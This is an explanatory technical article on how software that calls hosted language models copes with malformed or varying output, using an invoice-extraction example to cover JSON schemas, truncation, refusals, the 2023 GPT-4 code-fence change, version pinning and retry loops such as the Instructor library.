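# Output-format failures and run-to-run randomness in software that calls language models

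## How a program calls a language model, and how the response can fail it

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces a likely continuation. Most people use one in a chat window, where they read the answer themselves and can ignore an odd layout or a stray sentence. Software developers also call models from inside other programs, much as they would call a function that looks up a postcode. The calling program sends text over the internet to a company that hosts the model, using an application programming interface (API), and passes whatever comes back to the next step. Developers call a chain of such steps, with no person reading in between, a pipeline.

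An ordinary function returns the type of value its author declared, and most functions return the same result each time for the same input. By default, a language model guarantees neither. Its response may be in a format that the next program cannot read, and the same request may produce a different response when sent again. These problems often occur together, but they have different causes and remedies.

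A small bookkeeping task is enough to show both. A dental practice receives this invoice by email:

```
Harlow Paper Ltd
Invoice 2217        Date: 4 March 2026
Bill to: Mercer Dental
Net                 1,033.75
VAT at 20%            206.75
Total due           1,240.50
```

The practice's software sends the text to a hosted model, with an instruction to return the supplier's name, the date and the total. It expects this back:

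```json
{"supplier": "Harlow Paper Ltd", "date": "2026-03-04", "total": 1240.50}
```

The software then writes the three values into a ledger and schedules a payment. Nobody checks the result until the end of the month. The task is common. *Structured outputs*, a developer guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has nearly the same example but adds an invoice number and a list of items.

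The program needs the answer in JSON, a text format for data. JSON encloses pairs of names and values in curly braces and separates the pairs with commas. Quotation marks go around names and text but not numbers. A parser is software that reads text by these rules and either builds a data structure that the program can use or stops with an error.

Correct syntax does not make the data useful, since `{"colour": "blue"}` is perfectly good JSON and worthless to a ledger. JSON Schema, a language itself written in JSON, lets a developer state which fields and types a document must have. For the invoice:

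```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "supplier": {"type": "string"},
    "date": {"type": "string", "format": "date"},
    "total": {"type": "number"}
  },
  "required": ["supplier", "date", "total"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The last line rules out extra fields. A validator compares parsed data with a schema like this one and reports each mismatch.

An API response also includes a finish reason, a field that records why generation stopped. In OpenAI's API, its values include `stop` for a natural end and `length` for reaching the output limit. Anthropic's equivalents are `end_turn` and `max_tokens`.

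### How the text comes out

The model writes the JSON object one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one. Anthropic's *Glossary* estimates that a Claude token covers about 3.5 English characters, so the 72-character answer above is about twenty tokens long, probably more, because digits and punctuation tend to split into smaller pieces than words do. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit. The software turns the logits into probabilities, picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text.

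The conversion from logits to probabilities uses the softmax function. If token *i* has logit $y_i$ and the temperature is $T$, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{y_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{y_j/T}}$$

Suppose the model has just written `"total": ` and the next token can only be the digit `1`, with logit 2, or a quotation mark, with logit 1. (A real model would probably show a far larger gap here.) At temperature 1, the digit's probability is $e^2/(e^2+e^1) = 7.39/10.11$, or about 73%, and the quotation mark gets the remaining 27%. Dividing by a temperature of 0.5 doubles the logits to 4 and 2, and the split becomes 88% to 12%. At temperature 2 it is 62% to 38%. The gap between candidates narrows as the temperature rises.

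Sampling means picking the next token at random according to these probabilities. In the example, about 27 runs in 100 at temperature 1 would begin the total with a quotation mark, making it text when the ledger needs a number.

The formula would divide by zero at temperature zero, so software handles this setting separately by always choosing the token with the highest logit. This is called greedy decoding, and the formula approaches it as the temperature falls toward zero. At a temperature of 0.1, the digit already has a probability of 99.995%.

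The longer a sampled answer is, the less likely it is to match the greedy answer. If the greedy choice has a probability of 99% at every step, a sampled answer of 20 tokens matches the greedy answer in full about 82% of the time, and one of 200 tokens about 13% of the time. A caller who wants the same text every time should therefore set the temperature to zero, but even then, according to Anthropic's glossary, identical inputs may produce different outputs, whether the request goes to Anthropic itself or to another cloud provider. This remaining variation comes from arithmetic in the serving stack (the software and hardware that run the model), not from the sampling step.

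Many of the newest models no longer let developers choose the temperature. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* instructs developers to remove the temperature setting from any request in which the model reasons before answering, and GPT-6 Astra always reasons. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, the company's API returns an error if a request to Claude Opus 5 sets a temperature other than the default. Real Python, a programming tutorial site, gives that default as 1.0 and says the restriction began with the models after Claude Opus 4.6. At a fixed temperature of 1 the model always samples, so developers who use these models have to design for varying output from the start.

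### Six failures on one invoice

For the Harlow invoice, the usual failures look like this.

| Failure | Sample response | Earliest check that catches it |
|---|---|---|
| Text or code fences around the data | `Here is the data: {"supplier": "Harlow Paper Ltd", "date": "2026-03-04", "total": 1240.50}` | Parser |
| Broken syntax | `{"supplier": "Harlow Paper Ltd", "date": "2026-03-04", "total": 1,240.50}` | Parser |
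| Missing or wrongly typed field | `{"supplier": "Harlow Paper Ltd", "total": "1,240.50"}` | Validator |
| Output cut off at the length limit | `{"supplier": "Harlow Paper Ltd", "date": "2026-03-04", "total": 12` | Finish reason |
| Refusal | `I'm sorry, but I can't help with this document.` | Refusal field or finish reason, depending on the API |
| Correct form, wrong value | `{"supplier": "Harlow Paper Ltd", "date": "2026-03-04", "total": 1033.75}` | Comparison with the invoice |

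The first two rows are parse failures because the receiving program cannot read the response as JSON. One cause is extra text wrapped around the JSON, such as a friendly opening sentence or a code fence, which is a row of three backticks. Chat windows display fenced text in a box, but a JSON parser rejects the first backtick. The data inside the wrapping may be perfect, and a program can often recover it by stripping the wrapping.

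Syntax errors can be harder to spot. A person reads `1,240.50` without trouble, but in JSON the comma ends the value and a field name in quotation marks must come next, so the parser fails at `240.50`. A comma after the last field is also an error. Sometimes the error comes from the developer's own prompt. Together AI, a company that hosts models for others, advises developers in *Troubleshooting structured output generation* to check any sample JSON they put in the prompt, because the model will copy its syntax errors.

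The response in the third row parses but violates the schema, because the date is missing and the total is given as text. Without a validator, the problem shows up later and somewhere else. For example, a JavaScript program that adds 100 to the text `"1,240.50"` gets `"1,240.50100"` and no error message. According to OpenAI's current guide, *Structured Outputs*, the company's older JSON mode ensures that output parses, apart from some edge cases, but not that it contains any particular fields. For that mode, OpenAI recommends using a validation library, with retries where needed.

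Both companies now also offer to enforce the schema during generation by constrained decoding, which blocks any token that would violate the schema at each step. This prevents most of the failures in the first three rows, but the other three can still occur. Anthropic and OpenAI both warn in their guides of refusals and of output cut off at the length limit, and OpenAI adds that a response in the right form can still contain mistakes.

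A response is cut off when it reaches the caller's cap on output tokens. The parser would catch this failure too, because an object without its closing brace never parses, but it would report only a syntax error. The finish reason shows that the response hit the cap. Anthropic advises retrying with a higher cap; a retry under the old one will probably fail in the same place. A program that tries to repair the text without checking the finish reason can do harm. In the sample above, adding the missing brace turns the fragment into a valid record with a total of 12.

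Truncation is also easier to cause than it used to be. Recent models write out reasoning before the answer, and on Claude Opus 5 those tokens count toward the same cap, even when the API does not return the reasoning text. Developers can switch the reasoning off on that model at most settings, but not on its successor, according to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*. A cap of 100 tokens, enough for a twenty-token invoice record, may now run out before the model writes the first brace. The reasoning can also arrive as a separate block ahead of the text. Code that takes the first block as the answer then gets an empty one, even though the model may have done the task correctly.

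Refusals are easy to miss because the API reports them as successes. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024), which announced schema enforcement, includes a sample refusal whose finish reason is `stop`, the same as for a good answer. The refusal message is in a separate `refusal` field and the usual content field is absent, so a program that checks only the finish reason lets the refusal through. Anthropic's API sets the finish reason to `refusal`, but Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* notes that the response arrives with HTTP status 200, the web's code for success, so code that checks only for failed requests will miss it. Paper invoices are unlikely to trigger a safety filter, but Claude Opus 5.5 runs classifiers for biology and cybersecurity, and an invoice for bacterial cultures or a penetration test might conceivably trigger one. Anthropic's usual remedy is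 to send the refused request to another Claude model.

The last row is a value error. The finish reason is normal, the JSON parses, and all three fields have the right types, but the practice underpays its supplier by 206.75 because the model returned the net amount instead of the total. No format check can catch this, so the program needs something to compare the number with. It could ask for the net amount and the tax too, and test whether they add up to the total. That works on this invoice (1,033.75 + 206.75 = 1,240.50) but would not catch a wrong date or a customer's name in the supplier field.

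A strict schema can even cause value errors. According to OpenAI's guide, the model always tries to fit the schema, so it may invent values when the input has nothing to do with the task. If someone forwards a delivery note with no prices on it, the invoice schema still requires a number for the total. Developers can make invented values less likely by also allowing the field to be `null`, JSON's marker for an absent value, and by stating in the prompt when to use it.

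### Usable, and the same again

Every check in the table determines whether the program can use a response. The same request may also produce a different response when repeated, which engineers call nondeterminism. Inspecting a single response cannot detect this, so it needs a separate test.

A response can be repeatable and still unusable. For example, a model might report the net amount as the total on every run, or always wrap its JSON in a code fence. Sending the request again does not fix these errors, so the developer has to change the prompt, the schema or the receiving code.

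Responses can also differ in ways that don't affect the program. If one run puts the total first and another puts the supplier first, the parser turns both into the same data. Differences in the values are harder to handle. A model might return "Harlow Paper Ltd" on Monday and "Harlow Paper" on Tuesday. Both names pass every check, and an accountant would accept either, but a ledger that matches suppliers by name would then have two accounts for one company. If the same invoice arrives twice, a search for duplicate payments may miss the second copy.

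Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, sent the same multiple-choice questions to five models ten times each at temperature zero. They counted how often all ten responses were identical strings, and how often a program extracted the same answer from all ten. On one task of 250 questions, about humorous edits to the names of bands and films, OpenAI's GPT-4o did not produce ten identical strings for any question, but the extracted answer was the same in all ten runs for 95.2% of the questions. Ten identical wrong answers also count as agreement. A person would hardly notice the differences in wording, but Atil and colleagues point out that they can matter a good deal to a program that has to parse the responses.

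## GPT-4's extra code fences in 2023

A pipeline can start failing when nobody has touched its prompt or code, because the company that hosts the model has changed the model. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) measured an early and much-discussed case in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* They compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, which were then OpenAI's main models, on the same tasks, one of which was writing short programs.

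Chen and colleagues took the 50 newest "easy" problems from LeetCode, a website that sets programming exercises and runs submitted answers against tests. They chose new problems because a model's training data might have included older ones and their solutions. Each prompt contained the problem description, a Python template and an instruction to return only the code. The researchers sent every response unedited to LeetCode's automatic judge and called it "directly executable" if the judge accepted it, which required the right answers as well as valid Python.

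The judge accepted 52% of the March GPT-4's responses (26 programs) and 10% of the June version's (5 programs). GPT-3.5's acceptance rate fell from 22% to 2%.

Chen and colleagues traced the fall to a change in formatting. In their example, the June version of GPT-4 wrote almost the same program as the March version, with a few more comments, but wrapped it in code fences, with the word `python` after the opening one. The fences are Markdown, a notation for formatting plain text, and were probably meant for display in a chat window. A Python interpreter, like a JSON parser, stops at the first backtick, so none of the program runs.

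The first version of the study stopped there. A later version added a second score, for the same responses with the non-code text removed.

| Model version | Accepted as returned | Accepted after removing non-code text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 52% | 52% |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 10% | 70% |
| GPT-3.5, March 2023 | 22% | 46% |
| GPT-3.5, June 2023 | 2% | 48% |

So the judge rejected 30 correct programs from the June GPT-4 because of the extra text around them. In March, it had already rejected 12 correct programs from GPT-3.5 for the same reason.

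The two GPT-4 comparisons used only 50 problems. If the two versions' results are treated as independent samples, the fall from 52% to 10% is about five standard errors, far too large to be chance. The rise from 52% to 70% is just under two standard errors, which is modest evidence that the June version wrote better code.

GPT-4's compliance with other formats also changed. When Chen and colleagues asked for a yes or no inside square brackets, the March version complied 99.5% of the time and the June version 0.5%. The June version used the brackets but consistently capitalised the first letter. The update improved results in another test, which used a question-answering program from LangChain, a popular toolkit for building on language models. The program expected each response in a fixed pattern, and its exact-match score with GPT-4 rose from 1.2% in March to 37.8% in June. One explanation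 the researchers give is that the March version ignored the pattern. In one example, it found the right answer but the program reported that it could not parse the output.

### Changed behaviour or lost ability

Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) argued in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that the study did not show that GPT-4 was getting worse, although many readers had taken it as proof. They distinguish a model's capabilities, which come mostly from a long and expensive first stage of training, from its behaviour, which companies adjust often and cheaply through further training, or fine-tuning. A model can keep an ability but stop showing it in response to a particular prompt.

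Chen and colleagues reported that GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, but all 500 numbers in their test were prime. Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers and found that both versions were guessing, with the March version almost always answering "prime" and the June version almost always answering "composite".

Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the study had not evaluated whether the code was correct, so the newer model's attempt to be helpful counted against it. This is slightly unfair, because the measure did require programs to pass the tests, but it could not distinguish a wrong program from a correct one in a code fence. The later table settles the point in their favour, since the score no longer falls once the fences are removed.

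The objection is little help to someone running a pipeline, though. A developer who passed GPT-4's responses straight to an interpreter would have gone from 26 working programs to 5, while one who already stripped the fences, which takes a few lines of code, would have gone from 26 to 35. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that software built on the API may break when the model's behaviour shifts, and that it is little comfort to hear that the ability is still there under a different prompt. The programmer Simon Willison (2023), who also doubted that GPT-4 was getting weaker, thought the bigger story might be the lack of release notes.

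Chen and colleagues found the fall from 52% to 10% by comparing two versions of GPT-4 that OpenAI offered separately, and developers could choose between them. Later accounts sometimes overstate what happened. For example, *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) describes the fall as happening without any version change.

### Format changes since then

OpenAI has replaced the models behind the 2023 percentages many times, and its default formatting has kept changing. Starting with the December 2024 version of o1, its reasoning models in the API avoided Markdown unless the developer's message began with "Formatting re-enabled". One developer in the forum thread *O1 API doesn't separate code blocks with three backticks* had changed only the model name and found that the fences around code were gone. Willison saw o3-mini printing bullet characters where he expected Markdown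 asterisks and at first thought it was a bug. When o3 and o4-mini came out, a developer reported in *o3 / o4-mini Restore Markdown Formatting* that the documented phrase no longer worked. By 2026 the default had changed back, and OpenAI warns that GPT-6 Astra tends to use lists, tables and Markdown.

Chishti and colleagues tried to measure such changes across seven Claude models, from Haiku 3.5 to Opus 4.6. They wrote 25 prompts for authentication code, data validation and structured output, and ran each three to five times by hand in the web interface. Authentication and database code stayed stable, but the output for JSON tasks varied more between models. Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in an extra object of metadata, Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript where the prompt wanted Python, and Haiku 3.5 added explanations to answers that should have contained only code. These examples don't show how often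 such failures occur, and the web interface gave no control over the exact model version. The researchers also saw one Sonnet 4 function pass its tests one day and fail the next, which they took as a sign of a silent change, though ordinary sampling could produce the same result.

Fences remain common, at least in smaller models. *Less Is More* (2026), an account of building small models into a mobile app, reports fences around the JSON in most early calls. Adding "No markdown, no code fences" to the prompt cut the rate only to about 20–30%. In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Extract and Translate Medical Information* (2026), a test on doctors' notes, the DeepSeek and Phi models consistently fenced their JSON, gpt-oss:20b occasionally did, and Mistral always returned the right format. Switching between these models may therefore add or remove fences even if the prompt stays the same.

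### Fixed versions and their expiry

Hosted models often have two kinds of name. An alias, such as `gpt-4o`, refers to whichever version the company currently assigns to it. A snapshot, such as `gpt-4o-2024-11-20`, refers to one fixed version, and naming a snapshot in code is called pinning. *LLM Code Smells* (Chenail-Larcher, Mahmoudi and colleagues, 2026) lists failure to pin as one of nine poor practices in software that calls language models, because an alias lets behaviour change with no edit to the program.

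Pinning the model by naming the March snapshot would have prevented the 2023 breakage, but pinning only postpones the change. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, the March snapshot of GPT-4 shut down on 26 March 2026, and the June one was due to follow on 23 October. Chenail-Larcher and colleagues' example of a properly pinned model, `gpt-4o-2024-11-20`, shuts down on 14 January 2027. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, three for specialised variants and perhaps two weeks for previews, yet it announced that January date only three months ahead. A program can check for a shutdown date in the optional `shutdown_date` field of OpenAI's list of models.

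An intermediary can also override a pinned model version. Make, a service for automating office tasks, told customers in *OpenAI model deprecations on March 26, 2026* that requests to the retired GPT-4 versions would automatically go to GPT-4.1. The menu might still display the old name, and workflows would keep running with no error to prompt anyone to check the output format.

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that serve their own models. All nine offered dated or otherwise versioned names, but only five documented a snapshot that developers could pin, and only two published a list showing which snapshot each alias currently meant. The name `deepseek-chat` covered ten documented releases in nineteen months. An undated name can also look like a changing alias when it is fixed, as with the identifiers Anthropic has used since its Claude 4.6 generation.

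Even a real snapshot fixes only part of what produces the response. Companies can change the system prompt (standing instructions placed ahead of the user's text), the safety filters or the numerical precision around the same model. Faults in the serving stack can also lower quality, as happened at Anthropic in August 2025. Abraham and Bucknall found no company that let an outsider verify that the model answering a request was the one described in the company's published evaluations.

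Some outside monitoring is possible. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) tracked 189 model services for more than four months by requesting a single token's probabilities from each one every hour. It identified 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models whose weights anyone can download. A service can change even when its model's weights are public, because the company hosting the model decides how to run it.

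### Extracting the code

A more tolerant receiving program would also have rescued the June 2023 responses. In Python, a simple extractor takes two lines:

```python
match = re.search(r"`{3}\w*\n(.*?)`{3}", response, re.DOTALL)
code = match.group(1) if match else response
```

The first line matches three backticks, an optional language name, a line break and everything up to the next three backticks. The second uses the whole response if there is no fence, so the extractor works on both the March and June styles. A version that raised an error when it found no fence would have failed on o1.

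The code extractor still makes mistakes. If a response contains two fenced blocks, such as an installation command followed by the program, the extractor returns the command. If the response reaches its length limit before the closing fence, the extractor finds no match and passes the opening backticks to the interpreter. If the code is unfenced and follows a sentence of explanation, the extractor passes on both, and the interpreter rejects the sentence.

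Nested fences cause errors that are harder to detect. When a model writes a file that itself contains a fenced example, such as installation instructions, the search for the closing fence stops at the first inner fence and returns only part of the file. If the file is plain text, the missing part causes no syntax error, so later steps may not detect the problem. *LatentMD* (2026), a benchmark of this type of failure, cites reports of trouble with nested code blocks in Open WebUI, a chat interface, and in OpenAI's ChatKit. It also cites a Microsoft coding tool that added extra fences to files containing code blocks.

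### Stored test prompts

Both remedies depend on the developer knowing when the format has changed. A developer can check for changes by running a fixed set of prompts with known answers before adopting a new model version. Mercer Dental's software might use 50 old invoices whose supplier, date and total an accountant has confirmed. The test should check that each response parses, fits the schema and has the right values. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends running such a set whenever the model, the prompt template or the underlying documents change. It advises against requiring identical text, because that would flag harmless rewording.

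An update can raise a model's total score even when the new version fails problems the old one solved, so a developer has to compare results item by item. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared old and new versions of freely downloadable models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On one set of programming problems, the old versions solved between 121 and 296, depending on the model, and each new version failed between 17 and 40 of those.

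Randomness also means that a small set of test prompts can miss a change. Suppose a new version adds a fence to 2% of its responses. Fifty prompts, each run once, would miss this about 36% of the time ($0.98^{50}$). Running each prompt three times lowers that chance to about 5%. Chishti and colleagues saw identical prompts pass every check in one run and fail in another, and they regard the number of runs needed as an open question. They also have no good rule for choosing the prompts. They built their own set from failures they anticipated, and it is easy to leave out a change like the 2023 fences if nobody has seen it before.

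A test that runs only when the developer changes something will miss a change that the provider makes to the model behind an alias. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) therefore also recommends monitoring error rates in live use and running a few "canary" prompts chosen to reveal shifts in the model's characteristic behaviour. Chishti and colleagues propose a gate that blocks an update until it meets set thresholds, such as 100% compliance with the output format. The gate works only while the old version is available. After the shutdown date, the developer must fix the prompt or switch to another model.

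OpenAI advises developers to run representative requests on both models before switching, which is possible only while both are available. OpenAI's Evals platform, where developers could store and run such tests, became read-only on 31 October 2026, with its shutdown scheduled for 30 November. The company directs users to Promptfoo, a separate testing tool.

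## The Instructor library: checking a response and asking again

Stored test prompts can show that a new model version breaks a format, but programs must also handle bad responses that arrive when the model hasn't changed. In 2023 many developers handled them by sending the request again; OpenAI later listed "retrying requests repeatedly" among their usual workarounds. Instructor, an open-source Python library that Jason Liu released that year, let developers automate this with a few lines of code. It checks each response against a type the developer has declared and, if the check fails, sends the error back to the model and asks again. OpenAI credited Instructor as one of the inspirations for its own schema enforcement.

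### The loop

Instructor relies on Pydantic, a Python library in which a developer declares a record's fields and types as a class. This class describes the Harlow invoice, with the net amount and tax added so that the program can check the sum:

```python
import datetime as dt
import instructor
from pydantic import BaseModel, model_validator

class Invoice(BaseModel):
    supplier: str
    date: dt.date
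    net: float
    tax: float
    total: float

    @model_validator(mode="after")
    def adds_up(self):
        if abs(self.net + self.tax - self.total) > 0.005:
            raise ValueError("net plus tax must equal total")
        return self

client = instructor.from_provider("openai/gpt-4.1-mini")
invoice = client.create(
    response_model=Invoice,
    messages=[{"role": "user", "content": "Extract: " + invoice_text}],
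    max_retries=2,
)
```

Instructor converts the class into a JSON Schema and sends it with the request. It then parses the response, checks the type of every field and runs the developer's own validators, in this case `adds_up`. If everything passes, the program receives an `Invoice` object.

If the model again gives the net amount as the total, the sum does not match and the validator raises an error. The library then adds the error to the prompt as feedback and asks the model again, according to *Retry Mechanisms*, a guide in Instructor's documentation. With `max_retries=2`, it raises an exception after three failed attempts. The 2023 version did the same with a plain `while` loop, which caught broken JSON as well as Pydantic errors, according to *Reasking When Validation Fails* (2023).

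The loop catches only the errors that its checks detect. By default Pydantic converts the text `"1240.50"` into a number, though it rejects `"1,240.50"`. The model can also satisfy a check with a wrong value. The error message above shows that three numbers disagree but not which one is wrong, so the model could make the record pass by setting the tax to zero.

### What to do with a response that fails

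The fix for unreadable text that takes the least compute is to repair it by fixed rules, without calling the model again. The popular Python package json_repair adds missing quotation marks, commas and brackets and removes stray prose. According to its documentation, models' mistakes are "simple enough to be fixed without destroying the content". This is true of a comma after the last field, but not of the truncated Harlow record, whose total became 12.

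Rules can also change data in ways that no later check will detect. The package fills some missing values with `null` or an empty string. Given a schema, it can remove fields that the schema does not allow. In its "salvage" mode, it also drops list items that it cannot repair and may fill a missing required field with the first permitted value. If an invoice schema allowed the currencies `GBP` and `EUR`, in that order, a missing currency could be filled in as `GBP`, and a line item with "N/A" as its price could disappear from the list. Strict mode instead raises an error for ambiguous structures such as duplicate field names, but it does not work with a schema.

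Removing a code fence is much safer, but it often exposes another failure. In *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, Amit Verma (2026) ran a loop much like Instructor's on nine OpenAI and Anthropic models. Each question went through three steps, each with its own Pydantic schema in the prompt. A failed step got up to three more attempts with the error attached. Of 3,997 attempts, 1,126 failed, and 681 of the failures began with a code fence, although the prompt forbade them. When Verma removed the fences and validated again, only 327 of the 681 passed. The others also broke another rule, nearly always a field-length limit.

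A second model can also fix the text. LangChain, the toolkit whose question-answering program Chen and colleagues tested, offers a parser that passes misformatted text to a model for correction. In one example from its documentation, a list of films has single quotation marks where JSON needs double ones, which a model can correct without the original question. A missing value is harder to fix. In another LangChain example, the response is `{"action": "search"}` and the required search text is absent. The fixing model does not receive the original question, so it fills the gap with the word "input". The result passes validation, and the program would search for "input". LangChain's alternative parser sends the original prompt along with the bad response, which makes a correct repair possible.

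The remaining choice is to ask the original model again, with or without the error message. Amit Verma's results suggest that the message helps when a model makes the same mistake every time. All 475 of Claude Haiku 4.5's first attempts had code fences and failed. After one error message, 240 passed. Fences remained in 165 of the second attempts and in none of the later ones. Every retry in the study included an error message, so the results don't separate the effect of the message from the effect of another attempt. But Haiku ran at temperature zero and had produced a fence every time, so sending the same request again would probably have produced fences again.

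In other tasks, error messages made retries less successful. Yuvraj Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, gave 378 short programming tasks to three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, a freely downloadable model. When a program failed its tests, the model either received the original request again or saw its failed program with the test results. With up to eight retries, the smallest model (1.5 billion parameters) solved 74.9% of the tasks when given only the original request and 68.8% with feedback. At 3 billion parameters the figures were 77.8% and 73.5%, and at 7 billion the two were level. Models that saw their failed program often wrote nearly the same one again. *Failing to Explore* (2026), a study of models on interactive search tasks, likewise reports that retrying without showing the error worked better than giving error messages, because models often repeated the invalid query.

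These results are compatible. A format error usually needs a small edit, such as deleting a fence or shortening a sentence, so staying close to the first answer does little harm, but a program built on the wrong idea needs a fresh start. Neither kind of retry helps a model that cannot produce the format at all. In *Harness Engineering as Categorical Architecture* (2026), two models with 8 billion parameters had to write code changes in a strict patch format, and retries with targeted corrections produced no usable submissions.

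A plain retry also needs some randomness. Yuvraj Verma found that greedy decoding returned byte-identical programs on every retry and raised the temperature to 0.8 for the experiment.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If each attempt fails independently with probability $p$, all $k$ attempts fail with probability $p^k$. For a call that fails 6.4% of the time, three attempts would all fail with probability $0.064^3$, or 0.026%, which is about one request in 3,800.

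Real inputs differ in difficulty, though. Suppose that 95% of invoices are easy and fail 2% of the time, while 5% are long, badly scanned or in an unusual layout and fail 90% of the time. One call still fails 6.4% of the time overall ($0.95 \times 0.02 + 0.05 \times 0.90$). After three attempts the rate is

$$0.95 \times 0.02^3 + 0.05 \times 0.90^3 = 0.0365$$

or about 3.6%, which is some 140 times the independent estimate.

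| Attempts | All fail, if independent | All fail, with 5% hard inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| 2 | 0.41% | 4.1% |
| 3 | 0.026% | 3.6% |
| 5 | 0.0001% | 3.0% |

For a company with 10,000 invoices a month, this is the difference between about three leftover invoices and 365. Retries quickly fix nearly all the failures on easy invoices, so later attempts are mostly on hard ones. When the failure rate $p$ varies between inputs, the average of $p^k$ is higher than the $k$-th power of the average $p$, so the figure that assumes independent failures is the best case for plain retries.

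A developer can test whether attempts are independent by comparing the failure rates of first and second attempts in the program's logs. If they are independent, the two rates should be about equal. In the example, 70% of the invoices that fail once are hard ones, so their second attempts fail 64% of the time, ten times the first-attempt rate.

Several studies show failures that persist in this way. According to *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026), small models' format errors stayed stable across repeated samples at three temperatures. In *UnpredictaBench* (2026), which measures how well models imitate random draws, the weak model Llama-3.2-1B needed a retry on 68.6% of calls in one category. Independent failures at that rate would have meant about 3.2 attempts per valid answer, but the model averaged 4.28. In *STEMGym* (2026), a benchmark in which models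 help to operate an electron microscope, GPT-5 mini consistently returned empty responses under a cap of 1,024 output tokens, even with three attempts.

Amit Verma's loop also left some errors unfixed: of Haiku's 475 failed first attempts, 451 eventually led to a valid answer and 24 ran out of retries. In all 24, the same field was too long on every attempt. The code fence hid this problem because the parser's error message did not mention length. In 23 of the 24 cases, the model received the length error only once before the retries ran out. Verma proposes removing the fence before writing the error message, so that the model receives the length error immediately, but has not tested the change.

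Sometimes a response fails because the schema is too strict. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed 28 of 178 attempts in one configuration, and 18 of those failures were texts slightly over a length limit, such as notes of 251 to 315 characters where the schema allowed 250. When Verma rechecked the stored responses against higher limits, the failure rate fell from 15.7% to 5.6%. Unless a downstream system needs the shorter text, raising the limit is better than paying for retries.

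### Which answers get through

A plain retry discards the responses that fail and keeps the first one that passes. Let $v$ be the probability that a response passes the check and $P(y)$ the probability of one particular passing response $y$. A loop of $k$ attempts returns $y$ with probability

$$P(y)\left[1 + (1-v) + \dots + (1-v)^{k-1}\right] = P(y)\,\frac{1-(1-v)^k}{v}$$

and returns some answer with probability $1-(1-v)^k$. Dividing the first by the second gives $P(y)/v$, which is the model's own distribution conditioned on validity. The number of attempts cancels out. More retries make an answer more likely to arrive, but they do not make it more likely to be right.

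Suppose the model writes the correct total for the Harlow invoice as `1240.50` in 60% of responses and as `1,240.50`, which breaks the JSON, in 30%. In the remaining 10% it gives the VAT, `206.75`, which parses. The check rejects only responses with the correct amount, so 10 in 70 of those that pass, or 14%, are wrong, compared with 10% of all responses. Asking again until a response passes removes every parse failure but makes wrong payments more common.

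The effect reverses if the check is related to correctness. For example, if the model reports the net amount and tax correctly but gives the VAT as the total, `adds_up` rejects the record, and the retry is more likely to produce a correct one. Retrying with an error message is different because the longer prompt changes the model's output distribution.

*UnpredictaBench* discards invalid answers and samples again up to five times, reasoning that this doesn't bias its measurements. This is right for the distribution of valid answers. But if a model wrote some permitted values in a broken format more often than others, the results would under-represent those values.

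Conditioning also affects which inputs end up as records. In the mix of easy and hard invoices above, hard ones make up 5% of the invoices but only 1.4% of the records after three attempts. If one supplier's layout causes the failures, that supplier may be almost absent from the ledger, and a report on monthly spending would be wrong even if every stored record were correct.

### Cost, load and repeated payments

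In the same example, a loop with three attempts makes about 1.10 calls per invoice instead of one. But about 80% of the extra calls go to the hard invoices, which still fail 73% of the time. The number of calls rises much more when most attempts fail. In Amit Verma's study, Haiku needed 9.36 attempts per completed run, when the minimum was three. Each retry with feedback also sends a longer prompt than the previous attempt.

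Developers who count only Instructor's attempts may underestimate how many requests they make. OpenAI's and Anthropic's client libraries automatically retry some network and server errors, twice by default, and their setting has the same name as Instructor's, `max_retries`. With both set to 2, one extraction can lead to as many as nine requests. Instructor's *Retry Logic with Tenacity* gives an example with four requests but only two Instructor attempts: a rate-limit error, a response with invalid JSON, a server error and then a good response.

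Instructor can stop retrying after a set number of tokens, but it checks this budget only between attempts, so the last request may push the total over it. It also checks its numeric time limit only between attempts, so the limit does not interrupt a request already under way. A program with a hard deadline, such as a web page that must load within five seconds, has to cancel the whole operation from outside Instructor. Even then, the model's host may keep processing the request.

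Retries can also make an overload worse. If a model update added a fence to every response and the receiving program did not strip fences, a loop with three attempts would triple its traffic just when many other customers were probably retrying too. The usual remedy is exponential backoff, or roughly doubling the wait after each failure. Pydantic AI, a toolkit by the makers of Pydantic, does this when the server does not state how long to wait. Adding a random amount to each wait keeps programs that failed at the same time from all retrying at once. Instructor recommends up to five attempts for rate limits, with waits of up to one or two minutes, but only two or three for validation errors. Because a limit per request does not limit the total, a program with heavy traffic also needs a rule that suspends all retries when, say, a fifth of recent first attempts have failed.

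Extracting data from an invoice changes nothing outside the program, so it is safe to repeat. But if a developer puts extraction and payment scheduling inside one function and retries it, an error after the payment step causes a second payment. Retrying after a timeout can also pay twice, because the bank may have accepted the request before the connection failed. The payment should therefore come after the retry loop, once a record has passed every check, and should carry a unique key, such as the supplier's name plus invoice number 2217, so that the bank or ledger can recognise a repeat and ignore it.

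When Instructor reaches its retry limit, it raises an exception that includes the error from each failed attempt. The program should not catch this exception and store an empty record or a total of zero. Mercer Dental's software could first try another model, or a higher output cap if the finish reason shows truncation, because a changed request may succeed where identical ones have failed. If that fails too, it could put the invoice in a queue for the bookkeeper, with the original email and the errors attached. Once a person has read the queued invoices, they are good additions to the stored test prompts.

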